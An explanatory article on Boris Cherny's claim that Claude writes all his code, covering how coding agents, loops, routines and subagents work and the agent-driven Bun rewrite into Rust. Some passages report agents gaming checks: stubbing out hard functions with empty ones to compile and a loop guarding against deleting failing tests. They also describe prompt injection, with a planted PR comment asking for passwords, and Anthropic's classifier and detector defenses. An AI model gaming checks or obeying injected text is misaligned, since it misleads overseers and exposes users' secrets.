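# Boris Cherny's claim that he no longer writes code by hand

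## What is Claude Code, and how does an AI agent write software?

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created and leads Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, says he has written no code by hand since autumn 2025, because the company's AI model, Claude, now writes all his code. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*, reported that this had lasted eight months as of June.

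Claude Code is a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading files, changing them and running commands. It works through a programming task in repeated steps without a person typing the code. Writing code "by hand" here means typing or editing it personally. A programmer who tells an agent what to build and approves the result has written nothing by hand, even if the instructions took a lot of thought.

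### How a person fixes a bug

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as Python or JavaScript that a computer can translate into instructions and carry out. The codebase is the set of files that make up the program. A small phone app may have a few thousand lines of code, while a bank's systems may have many millions.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a customer who spends exactly $50 is still charged $5 for delivery. To fix this, a programmer first has to find the code that calculates the delivery charge. They search the codebase and find a line that makes delivery free if the total is greater than 50. The condition should be greater than or equal to 50, which in most languages means adding one character.

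The programmer makes the change in a private copy of the codebase, so the live shop isn't affected. The programmer then writes a test, a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. This test creates a made-up $50 order and checks that delivery is free. It stays in the codebase and will fail if someone later reintroduces the mistake. The programmer then saves the work as a commit, a record of exactly which lines changed, with the author, the date and a short explanation. The commits form a history, and the team can go back to any point in it.

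To share the fix, the programmer opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of changes for others to look at. Colleagues see the changes as a diff, with the old lines in red and the new ones in green. One of them reviews the request by reading it, asking questions and perhaps sending it back. Meanwhile, in a process called continuous integration (CI), servers automatically build the program with the proposed change and run the codebase's tests, often thousands of them, because a fix in one place can break something in another. When the reviewer is satisfied and the tests pass, someone merges the request into the shared codebase, and the shop gets the fix with its next release.

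Typing took only a second or two of all this, an extreme proportion because the bug is so small. In Platformer's spring 2026 interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny estimated that typing code used to take up about half his day, with the rest spent debugging, planning and talking to users.

### Completion, chat and agents

Programmers first used AI for code completion. The programmer types the start of a line, the model suggests the rest, and the programmer accepts it with a keystroke. According to *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic*, most tools did little more than this from 2021 to 2024. Completion is almost no help with the delivery bug, because the programmer must first find the faulty line and put the cursor on it, and by then the work is nearly done.

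In a chat window, the programmer can describe the problem, paste in the suspect code and get back a corrected version with an explanation. The model can now work on a whole function or file, but it has only the code the programmer pasted. The programmer still has to copy the answer back into the codebase, run the tests and paste in the error message if they fail. Anthropic's first attempt at a product, in 2022, was an assistant of this sort inside the code editor VS Code. It offered several possible answers to a question but could not search the codebase or run a test, according to 字母榜's *亲历者讲述：Claude Code是怎样炼成的？* (2026), which retells in Chinese the history of Claude Code that Anthropic published in July 2026.

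With an agent, the programmer states the desired result, and the software searches the codebase, changes the files and runs the tests. AI Engineer's *Claude Code & the evolution of agentic coding* (2025), a write-up of a conference talk by Cherny, describes this as a change "from completion to delegation". Better models were only part of what made it possible. Models could already write complete functions and files in 2024, as 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026) points out, but the products around them mostly allowed only suggestions in an editor.

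### The agent's working cycle

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. These phases repeat and run into one another until the task is complete. With the delivery bug, and an instruction to fix it and open a pull request, a run might go like this:

1. **Read.** The model requests a search of the codebase for the word "delivery", gets back a list of matching lines, and then requests the full text of the file that handles the checkout.
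2. **Plan.** It writes out what it will do: correct the comparison, add a test for an order of exactly $50, run all the tests.
3. **Edit.** It requests a change to the file, giving the old line and the new one, and adds the test.
4. **Run the tests.** The new test passes. An older one, which compares the sum at the checkout with the sum on the invoice, now fails.
5. **Read the error.** The message shows $50 at the checkout and $55 on the invoice. The model searches again and finds that the invoice file contains its own copy of the delivery rule, with the same mistake in it.
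6. **Edit again.** It changes the invoice file to use the checkout's rule, so that only one copy remains, and runs the tests once more. They pass.
7. **Submit.** It commits the change and opens a pull request with a short description. Review and CI then proceed as they would for a person's work.

Anthropic's own example, an instruction to fix failing tests, follows much the same steps, except that the agent runs the tests first because the failure is the only clue. Longer jobs take dozens of actions. The user can interrupt at any point to redirect the work, or type a comment that the model will take into account before its next step.

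The agent got further than a chat assistant would have, mainly because a real test run failed and the model received the output. A chat assistant with only the checkout file would have returned the same one-character correction, and the $5 would have stayed on the invoice until a customer complained. The agent also relied on a test that someone had written to compare the two sums. Without that test, it could have submitted half a fix with every check passing.

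### What the model does and what the harness does

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file on its own. The software that supplies its tools, instructions, permissions and memory is called the harness. Strictly speaking, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model, but most people use "Claude Code" to mean both.

When the model needs a file, it produces a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details. The harness reads the file, adds the contents to a record of the session and sends the record back to the model. A University of Virginia course page reduces this loop to a few lines of code. As long as the model's reply contains tool requests, the harness carries them out, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. The run ends when the model replies in plain text. The model therefore decides what to look at, what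 an error means, what to change and when the job is finished, while the harness carries out its requests within limits the user sets.

Those limits depend on the mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks the user before every file edit and command. Another mode allows edits and routine file operations without asking, but asks about the rest. In auto mode, the default for most sessions in recent versions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions by risk) reviews most actions in the background and blocks dangerous ones without asking the user. The harness also saves a copy of each file before an edit so that the user can restore it, but it can't do this for changes to a remote database.

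The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills that window. The harness then replaces the record of the session with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from the beginning. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a plain text file that the harness loads at the start of each session.

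People disagree about how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the harness, the system around it. In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka argues that the harness often matters as much as the model, and that this is why Claude Code can seem far more capable than the same model in a plain chat window. Cherny has always wanted a thin harness. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a 2025 podcast interview, he called the product "raw access to the model". 虎嗅网 reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions that Claude Code gives to the model Opus 5, after trials in which the model did better without them. The two views can be reconciled, because any model needs tools to do more than produce text, but a stronger model can do without advice on how to use them.

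The same cycle can run with nobody at the keyboard, in scheduled loops or in subagents that another agent starts. Cherny now does much of his work this way.

### Cherny and the origin of Claude Code

Cherny had a long career as a programmer before he stopped writing code by hand. He studied economics, dropped out of college to run a startup at 18, worked at a hedge fund and then went to Meta, where he became a principal engineer. Platformer reports that he spent five years there, and 虎嗅网 reports nearly seven, with responsibility for Instagram's server architecture and code quality. He also wrote *Programming TypeScript*, a book about the programming language. He joined Anthropic in September 2024.

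Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann had begun assembling Cherny's new team, Labs, in January of that year. Mann had noticed that nobody was yet selling a coding agent that could do real work. Station F's *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026) describes the team's job as finding out where the models' abilities could become products, and where products could supply signals for improving the models. Cherny's first idea was a modest code-checking tool, but Mann told him to try something bigger.

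Before Claude Code, Anthropic's researchers had spent several years teaching models to write code, then connecting them to a command line so that they could run the code and see the output. The researcher Dawn Drain has said that it took her an embarrassingly long time just to get a model to express a change as a diff, with the right lines removed and the right ones added. This work led to an internal tool called clide, which was slow and needed long, obscure commands, but could split a question about a whole folder of files among a hundred copies of a small Claude model. Cherny first came across it when he wrote a pull request by hand and a colleague, Adam Wolff, told him that he should have used clide. Cherny pasted in the description of the problem and clide produced the complete pull request, a change of five to ten lines, which struck him as technology from the future.

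Cherny built his prototype to learn Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs send text to its models. In about two days he had Claude CLI, which ran in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. Using a terminal meant he didn't have to design an interface. He asked the program what music he was listening to, and it found out. Cherny told Platformer that the model wrote a little code in AppleScript, a language he did not know, to query his music player. In 字母榜's retelling, it took a screenshot of the player and read the title from it. He has mentioned more than one version of the demonstration, so both accounts may be right, but in either case nobody had programmed the steps.

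He posted the demonstration on the company's messaging system, where it got two or three likes. The next day he found Robert Boyce, an engineer who sat near him, writing code with the tool.

Cherny calls what he had run into "product overhang", meaning that a model can do something but no product yet lets it. The coding tools on sale in 2024 were editors or additions to editors, designed around models that could finish a line. With a terminal and permission to use it, the same models could attempt whole tasks. For most programming in late 2024, though, the overhang was small. Cherny describes the best that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model available at the time, could do as "fancy autocomplete".

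The tool still spread quickly inside Anthropic. After a couple of months of changes, Cherny released a first version to the company, and a fifth of its engineers used it on the first day. Cherny recalled in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing them to use it. Anthropic formally approved the project in December 2024, and six or seven people spent two weeks turning the prototype into something outsiders could log in to. They worked quickly, with little formal review. They used the tool to fix its own code, and because updates were automatic, a user who complained might have a corrected version within minutes.

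### From preview to general release

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public as a research preview in February 2025. Early testers liked the idea but found many bugs. *How Claude Code Is Reshaping Software—and Anthropic* reports that the agent often made errors or got stuck in costly loops, which Cherny concedes. Opinions varied with the kind of work people did. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp who already worked mostly in the terminal, decided within five minutes that it would change everything, and went from desk to desk making colleagues install it. Tristan Hume, who optimizes software for speed at Anthropic, could use it only for a narrow set of tasks because his work depended on code for specialized chips that had no public documentation.

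Cherny, too, used Claude Code for only part of his coding at first. WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026) puts the tool's starting share of his code at 10%. He gave Latent Space a much higher figure in 2025, some time after the preview, when he guessed that Claude had written 80 or 90% of Claude Code's own code. The first figure covers his own output and the second a whole product, and they may be months apart. Both are also estimates from memory. In the Latent Space interview, he explained that Claude usually wrote the first version and a person stepped in if it was no good. He still preferred to do some jobs by hand, such as an intricate reorganization of how a program stores its data, because he had strong opinions about them and explaining those to the model took longer than typing the code himself.

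The turning point came in May 2025, when Anthropic released the Claude 4 models, of which Opus 4 was the most capable, and made Claude Code generally available. Gergely (2025), in *How Claude Code is built*, reported that usage grew more than tenfold in the next three months and that the product was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. 字母榜's retelling credits the new models, which agrees with Mann's rule of thumb from the project that developers should build something that works two or three times in ten today, because the next model may bring it to eight and the one after that past nine. But Claude Code also gained connections to code editors and to GitHub, the site where many teams keep their codebases, that same month, so the growth figures alone cannot separate the effect of a more capable agent from that of easier access.

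## What did Cherny say, and how well documented is it?

On April 20, 2026, Cherny said that the model had written 100% of his code since "October, November last year". He was on stage with Lauren Reeder of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, at the firm's annual gathering of AI founders and researchers in San Francisco. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) gives the date and lists him among the more than 150 attendees. Sequoia put the recording on YouTube two weeks later, so the interview is easily misdated to May. Glasp's *Why Is Coding Considered Solved?* (2026), a page about the video, shows the later date, May 4, and about 400,000 views.

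Cherny also said he shipped a few dozen pull requests every day, and that his record was 150 in one day. He called coding "solved", but only for the kind of code he writes.

### The claim from December to June

By then he had been making the claim for four months. The earliest detailed version is a post of December 27, 2025. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduced it the same day. Cherny recalled that a year earlier Claude had trouble writing even terminal commands correctly and worked for only seconds or minutes at a time. He wrote that he had now "landed" (merged) 259 pull requests in thirty days, and that Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5 had written every line.

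In late January he repeated the claim on X, in a reply to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Head of Claude Code* (2026), published on February 19, he put his daily number at "10, 20, 30". Two weeks later, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), he put it at 10 or 20. He spoke at the Paris startup campus Station F on March 11, to Platformer in late May, and at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Aspen on June 8, a talk Goldman (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*.

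Most of these statements put a date or a length of time on the change, so they can be compared by counting back.

| When he said it | How he put it | When he must have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2025 | "Every single line" in the last thirty days | By November 27 |
| Late January 2026 | "two+ months now" | By late November |
| February 19 | "since November" | November |
| March 11 | "since November" | November |
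| April 20 | "October, November last year" | October or November |
| Late May | "over six months" | Before late November |
| June 8 | "I think, eight months now" | About October 8 |

Only the June figure points clearly to October. If Cherny had last typed code on November 1, he would have gone seven months and one week without it when he spoke in Aspen. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying "I think", but the headline and the caption of the conference video, Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026), both omit those words. November is the better date because the February and March statements both give it and were made closer to the event.

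The release date of Opus 4.5 also favors November. Anthropic released the model on November 24, 2025, three days before the start of the thirty days that Cherny counted in December. If he stopped writing code by hand in October, he must have used an older model or had early access to the new one, which is quite possible for someone in his job. The change may also have been gradual. He could have had whole days of AI-written code in October and made his last correction by hand some weeks later. The accounts differ by about seven weeks at most, which is ordinary for something he was recalling from memory.

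Cherny appears to have last given a figure in June. On September 23 he spoke at the Computer History Museum in California (*In Conversation with Boris Cherny, Creator of Claude Code*, 2026). *Boris Cherny at the Computer History Museum* (Ko, 2026), an audience member's account, describes an evening largely about agents, the future of software development and the risks of AI. *Boris Cherny, Claude Code ile İş Dünyasında Devrim Yaratıyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish profile from November 15, describes him as a developer who loves writing code, but gives no newer figure either.

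### The December figures

The December post is the most useful of the statements because it gives totals for a fixed period: 259 pull requests, 497 commits, 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. That is about 8.6 pull requests a day, or about 12 if he worked only on weekdays. The average pull request contained about two commits, added about 154 lines and removed about 147.

The codebase therefore grew by only about 2,000 lines, or eight lines for each pull request. Cherny rounded both totals to the nearest thousand, so the true increase could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000. Much of the code can change with little net growth, because a diff counts a changed line as one line removed and one added. The one-character correction to the online shop's delivery rule, for example, would add one to each total. Totals this close together suggest that Claude spent much of the month changing or replacing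 existing code, but they would also be this close if Cherny had deleted a large old feature and Claude had written an equally large new one.

The average of 154 lines per pull request may also be much larger than the typical request. Renaming something that appears throughout a codebase can change thousands of lines in one pull request, and a few of those would raise the average considerably. The totals also don't separate the program itself from tests, or new code from code that Claude moved from one file to another.

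His later numbers are higher but harder to use. The two days in January add up to 49 pull requests, nearly a fifth of the December total, but he chose which days to mention. The record of 150 is more than half the December total. If "a few dozen" means about 30 a day, he was shipping some 900 a month by April, three and a half times the December rate. But he gave no line counts with it, and splitting the same work into smaller pull requests would also raise the number. The estimates from February and March range from 10 to 30 a day, which is too loose to show whether the rate was rising.

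### What "by hand" leaves out

Cherny's claim covers edits as well as new code. "I don't even make small edits by hand," he wrote in January, and in February he said he had not edited a single line since November. This excludes a common way of working with AI, in which the model writes a draft and the programmer corrects it by hand, as Cherny himself did for part of 2025.

Cherny still makes decisions about the code, and the percentage doesn't show who made them. Suppose he found the faulty line in the shop's delivery rule himself and told Claude exactly which character to add. The fix would count as 100% AI-written, although all the thinking was his. It would count the same if he only pasted in the customer's complaint and Claude worked out the rest. *Boris Cherny, le créateur de « Claude Code », l'outil de codage* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that he has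 conceded the percentage is no longer a relevant measure of AI's impact, since many engineers now let AI generate their code.

A figure of 100% also doesn't mean that using the model was always quicker. Typing a tiny correction in an open file can take less time than explaining it. A programmer who never types such corrections has either made a rule against it or no longer has the file open. The second may be true of Cherny. Traces' *Creator of Claude Code*, a summary of his interview on the startup investor Y Combinator's podcast, reports that he has uninstalled his code editor, and WorkOS also says that Claude Code has replaced it.

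Cherny's own work is now mostly deciding, checking and talking to people. When someone asked in February why Anthropic was still hiring developers, he answered that "someone has to prompt the Claudes", and that people also had to talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and choose what to build next (Willison, 2026). He told Lenny's Podcast that he still checked the code, because it had to be correct and safe, and that he didn't think anyone could be "totally hands-off" yet (Munis, 2026). By June, other Claude agents were reviewing code at Anthropic and a person gave the final approval. Cherny also answers users on social media. An agent collects their comments every half hour, but he told Platformer that he preferred to reply himself because talking to people was his favorite part of the job.

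He still calls all this coding. "I have never enjoyed coding as much as I do today," he said on the same podcast, according to the transcript on Versolexis, because he no longer had to deal with the minutiae. He uses "coding" to include work in which a person writes no code, so readers who take it to mean writing code will find some of his interviews contradictory.

What counts as "his" pull request may also have changed. The December post describes changes he landed using Claude. In Aspen he said that on many mornings he woke up to pull requests that Claude had thought of, written and tested overnight. If he counts those as his own, part of the rise since December comes from work he neither typed nor asked for, except by setting up the agents.

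### What outsiders can check

Anyone can confirm that Cherny said these things, because his posts were public and Sequoia, Fortune and the Computer History Museum all put video of him online. It is much harder to confirm what he did, because his pull requests go into Anthropic's private codebases, where outsiders cannot count them. Researchers can estimate how much Claude Code contributes to public projects on GitHub. Lenny's Newsletter, which publishes the podcast, put it at 4% of public commits in February, but that figure covers the tool's users in general.

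Access to the private code would show how many pull requests there were and how large they were, but it might not show whether Cherny typed any of the code himself. If he had fixed a typo in Claude's work before saving it, the commit could look the same as if Claude had written all of it. Only a log of the whole session, or someone watching him work, could show that he used the keyboard only to give instructions.

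The interviews don't provide that kind of check, since an interviewer can only ask Cherny and report his answer. Some interviewers also disclose ties to the industry. Casey Newton, who interviewed him for Platformer, is engaged to someone who works at Anthropic, and Lenny Rachitsky, who hosts Lenny's Newsletter, discloses that he may be an investor in the companies he discusses. There is no reason to think that either misquoted Cherny. But all seven reports rest on his own testimony, so their number doesn't make the claim better confirmed.

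Cherny has a strong commercial interest in people believing his claim. He made it while he was head of Claude Code, the product it promotes, and AI Engineer's 2026 conference biography, *Boris Cherny*, now gives his title as Head of Applications. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and more than $65 billion in July, and reported in September that the company was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. At the Aspen conference, Cherny also advised business customers worried about cost to compare Claude Code with the cost of an engineer instead of a $20-a-month coding assistant. That comparison is far more persuasive if Claude Code can do all of an engineer's coding, and Cherny can cite his own experience as an example.

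Others at Anthropic have given Cherny's claim some support, though they share his interest in it. Dario Amodei said at Davos in January that some of the company's engineers had stopped writing code themselves. He did not name Cherny, and he said these engineers edited the model's output, which Cherny says he no longer does. When Nolan asked the company for its figures, a spokesperson said that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across Anthropic and about 90% of the code for Claude Code.

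Those figures are consistent with what Cherny says about his own work, because his colleagues could have typed the rest, but they conflict with what he has said about everyone else's. In January he said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, and in the March interview with The Pragmatic Engineer he lowered that to something like 80%. In late May he told Platformer that Claude Code had been "100% written by Claude Code for over six months", which includes January, when the spokesperson said 90%. He and the spokesperson may have counted different files or changes, but more likely Cherny rounds up when he talks about a team or a company. He doesn't need a count to know whether he has typed any code himself, and his account of that has hardly changed, apart from the few weeks' uncertainty about when he stopped.

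## How do loops of agents replace writing code by hand?

A programmer who types every instruction and waits for the result can keep only a few agents busy, however fast the agents write code. Cherny avoids this limit with loops, which are jobs that restart an agent on a schedule, or repeatedly until some condition is met, without a new prompt from a person.

### The working day he described

At AI Ascent in April 2026, Cherny said he did most of his work from the Claude app on his phone. He had five to ten sessions open, with a few hundred agents running by day and a few thousand overnight, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the transcript. He also ran dozens of loops. Some maintained his pull requests. Others kept CI working by dealing with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. Another collected users' comments from X and grouped them.

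By June, Cherny was managing more agents. Goldman quotes him as saying he had "maybe a few hundred" running on the morning of his Aspen talk, and thousands or tens of thousands on some other days.

Cherny doesn't instruct most of the agents himself. If eight sessions contain 300 agents, he talks to eight, and those start the other 292. The totals are hard to interpret because he didn't define them. An agent that reads one file and reports back after a minute may count the same as one that works until morning, and "a few thousand overnight" could mean thousands running at once or thousands in total over the night.

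### The /loop command and its scheduler

A user starts a loop by typing /loop in a Claude Code session, followed by an interval and a prompt. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* suggests using loops to check on a deployment, a slow build or a pull request. Claude translates the interval into a cron expression, a Unix notation for scheduling jobs. A scheduler checks every second whether a job is due and, when one is, sends the prompt to the model again, as if the user had retyped it.

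The prompt waits if the model is busy. If several runs come due during one long task, the scheduler sends the prompt only once afterwards. It also shifts most jobs by a few minutes, so thousands of users' loops don't all call Anthropic's servers on the hour.

Both the interval and the prompt are optional. Without an interval, the model chooses a delay of one minute to one hour after each run and prints its reason. It might wait two minutes for a build that is nearly finished and an hour when nothing is happening. Without a prompt, the loop uses a built-in one. The model first continues any unfinished work from the conversation, then deals with review comments, failed CI runs and conflicts on the current pull request. If nothing is left to do, it looks for bugs or for code to simplify. Any user can get something close to Cherny's pull-request loop by running the command with no arguments.

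A loop of this kind belongs to one session. It stops if the user closes the terminal, unless the session has moved to the background. A recurring job also expires after seven days, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run.

### Routines

A routine is a loop that runs on Anthropic's servers, so it continues when the user's laptop is closed. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) appeared on April 14, six days before Cherny's talk at AI Ascent. Anthropic has since renamed routines "cloud scheduled tasks", but the old name remains in parts of the product and Cherny still uses it.

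A schedule can start a routine, and so can another program or an event on GitHub, such as a new pull request. Each scheduled run normally opens a fresh session and downloads its own copy of the codebase. The agent saves its changes to a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) whose name begins with "claude/". The agent can't rely on an earlier conversation, so the saved prompt has to describe the whole job, including what counts as success.

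Scheduled routines can run at most once an hour, so a loop that runs every 30 minutes, like the one for users' comments, needs /loop and a computer that stays on, unless Anthropic gives its own staff different limits. Rahul Sengottuvelu, the chief technology officer of Ramp, told Cherny he had been carrying his laptop around with the lid open so that his agents wouldn't stop, and Cherny replied that he knew exactly what Sengottuvelu meant.

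Two details in the documentation affect how to read Cherny's figures. Routines act through the user's GitHub account, so GitHub would list any pull requests that Cherny's routines opened overnight as his. The history page marks a run as successful if the session ended without an error, even if the agent didn't complete the task. Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to check whether it did.

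### Subagents and dynamic workflows

Loops repeat work over time, and subagents divide it up. The main agent writes a prompt for each subagent, which works in its own context window and sends back a result. Forty subagents can read forty folders without filling the main agent's window. A subagent with a fresh window is also a useful critic because it hasn't seen the reasoning that led to the code.

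In a dynamic workflow, the model decides how to split a large task among subagents, which of them can work in parallel and how often to check the results. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a conversation with Sengottuvelu and Ramp engineer Austin Ray, Cherny said he uses loops for repetitive work, such as looking after pull requests, and dynamic workflows for work whose steps nobody knows in advance.

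His example was an attempt to make Anthropic's CI faster. Nobody could list the necessary changes beforehand, because each improvement would reveal the next delay. Claude measured the system, used a workflow to find an improvement, and merged the change. It then used a routine to wake itself a day later, when there was data on the effect. It continued for days and, as Cherny recalls, reduced the median time from about 18 minutes to 6.

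Cherny thinks of a dynamic workflow as the highest setting for how much thinking the model may do. Researchers call the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training, test-time compute.

### Permission when nobody is at the keyboard

An agent that asks permission before every command can't keep working while its user is asleep. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team recalled in Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that with the first version she read every permission request extremely carefully and often refused. Loops became practical at scale only when someone other than the user could answer those requests.

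In auto mode, a second model called the classifier does this. A blocked agent can look for another way to do the job, but after repeated blocks the session stops and waits for a person. Users can also write rules that require a person's approval for particular actions, even in auto mode. Routines normally start in auto mode. A routine's saved prompt sets the agent's task but doesn't count as consent to individual actions, because nobody was present when the schedule started the run.

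The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. For example, a comment on a pull request could contain an instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger. Wu said that Anthropic had tested auto mode on its employees' use and had hired outside testers to attack it with prompt injections. In a talk at Y Combinator that 虎嗅网 published in Chinese in August, Cherny described three defenses: the model's own training, a detector for signs of an injection in the model's internal activity, and auto mode. He said that Anthropic could no longer produce a successful attack on its model Opus 5. An attacker could still succeed by finding a single method that Anthropic's testers didn't try.

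### One loop from start to finish

Cherny's pull-request loop fixes failed CI runs and rebases his changes, which means reapplying them on top of the newest version of the shared code. A loop that did this every half hour might start with a prompt like this one:

```
/loop 30m Check my open pull requests. If one conflicts with the
main branch, rebase it. If CI has failed, read the log, fix the cause
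and run the failing test before you push. Make small changes that
reviewers ask for. Never merge, and never delete or weaken a test.
Ask me about anything that changes what customers pay, or if the same
check fails three times. When no pull requests are open, cancel this
loop.
```

Suppose the free-delivery fix for the online shop is waiting for review. It corrects the rule in the checkout file and makes the invoice file use the same rule. "Pushing" means uploading new commits to the pull request, which starts CI again. The scheduler has shifted this loop by 11 minutes, so it runs at 11 and 41 minutes past each hour.

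| Time | What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:11 | CI is still running. | Nothing. |
| 9:41 | A colleague has renamed the delivery function, and the two changes to the checkout file conflict. | Rebases, keeping the new name and the corrected rule. Runs the test for a $50 order, which passes, and pushes. |
| 10:11 | CI reports a failure in the invoice test. The invoice file still uses the function's old name. | Corrects the name, runs the invoice test and pushes. |
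| 10:41 | CI has passed. A reviewer asks whether a $55 order with a $10 coupon should still get free delivery. | Leaves the question for the programmer, because the answer changes what customers pay. |
| 11:11 | The question is still open. | Nothing. |
| 11:41 | The programmer has answered no, the reviewer has approved, and someone has merged the request. | Cancels the loop. |

At 9:41 the agent mistakenly ran only one test. CI ran the others, and half an hour later the same loop read the failure and fixed it. The programmer spent perhaps a minute on the coupon question and typed no code. Without the loop, they would have had to notice the conflict and then the failure, and each time either fix it or prompt an agent to.

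A model can misunderstand or ignore the limits in its prompt. A team can ensure that no agent merges its own work by setting a GitHub rule that requires a person's approval, as long as the agent's account can't bypass the rule.

A loop set to a 30-minute interval runs 48 times a day, or 336 times in the seven days before it expires. Most of those runs have nothing to do. Two dozen such loops would run 1,152 times a day, and if each run started two subagents, that would make 2,304 subagents a day. Cherny's "few thousand" is therefore plausible for someone with dozens of loops, even if most of the agents last only a minute or two.

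### "Another Claude does the prompting"

In Aspen, Cherny said that the user no longer prompts Claude: "It's actually another Claude that does the prompting." His description covers two arrangements. In a scheduled loop, a scheduler repeatedly sends the model the same prompt, which a person usually wrote. In a dynamic workflow, the main agent writes new prompts for its subagents that a person may never read.

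A person still has to write the first instruction. In the conversation with Ramp, Cherny described an experiment that Claude ran on a new feature for several weeks after a single prompt, where he would previously have prompted every step. Claude wrote the code, checked the next day that the groups of users were balanced, showed the feature to more people, and finally proposed the winning version. "I wasn't in the loop at all," Cherny said, but he also said that he had asked for the experiment and approved the pull request.

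Writing these loops is more like writing a good brief than programming. The pull-request prompt above has to cover the case where an agent deletes a failing test to make CI pass. If it doesn't, the programmer adds a sentence, which changes the loop's behavior from the next run on. The largest public example of this approach is the translation of a whole product from one programming language into another.

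### The rewrite of Bun

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year, mostly in the language Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves when they have finished with it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release it too early or twice, the program can crash. Bun had many bugs of this kind. Rust, another language, prevents a large share of them because its compiler, the program that translates source code for the computer, rejects code that contains them.

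Most of what outsiders know about the rewrite comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he discloses this at the top of his account. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. On May 6, while the rewrite was under way, he and Cherny gave a public demonstration together, which Anthropic's *Live coding session with Boris Cherny and Jarred Sumner* (2026) advertised as a look at their everyday work. Outsiders can check many of Sumner's figures, unlike Cherny's, because Bun's codebase is public.

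The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and said he would never have given up a year of other improvements for it. He chose a mechanical translation that kept the old structure and changed as little behavior as possible.

Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the answers in a guide for the other agents. A workflow then examined how long the program needed each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to make explicit. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

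About 50 dynamic workflows did the work, all built from the same basic unit. One agent wrote or fixed some code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents working in four copies of the codebase wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

The first attempt failed within two minutes. Agents that shared a copy of the code used a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, including those of the other agents. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid the command. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped doing this after a few hours. Throughout the project, he corrected the instructions and let the agents repair the code.

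After the agents had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents. According to Gergely in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents worked on these from midnight until 11:30 in the morning, while Sumner and his team got some sleep. The next job was to get the program to start, and then to pass its tests.

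The project depended on those tests. Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust version. On one Linux system, the 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks. The first full CI run had failures in 972 test files, and two days later 23 files still had failures. Sumner merged the new version on May 14, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked this himself.

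### Six days, eleven days or three months

Accounts of the rewrite give different durations because they stop at different points. devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* gives six days, based on Sumner's announcement on May 9 that 99.8% of the tests passed, which leaves about 120 failures in a suite of 60,000. He also said then that there was a very high chance he would throw the code away. The eleven-day figure covers May 3 to the merge. The 960,000 lines are probably new Rust code, since the Zig original was much shorter and the final change added just over a million lines.

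In 虎嗅网's translation of his talk, Cherny says a single prompt drove the whole rewrite for eleven days. Sumner's much more detailed account contradicts this. He spent most of those days watching the workflows, reading their output and having Claude change them. It was still a remarkable amount of work for one engineer to direct.

Users had to wait much longer for a finished product. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release in Rust on August 20, exactly 14 weeks after the merge. That release also contained many new features, so the translation wasn't the only cause of the wait. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen lists several release dates that Sumner announced and missed, starting with July 7.

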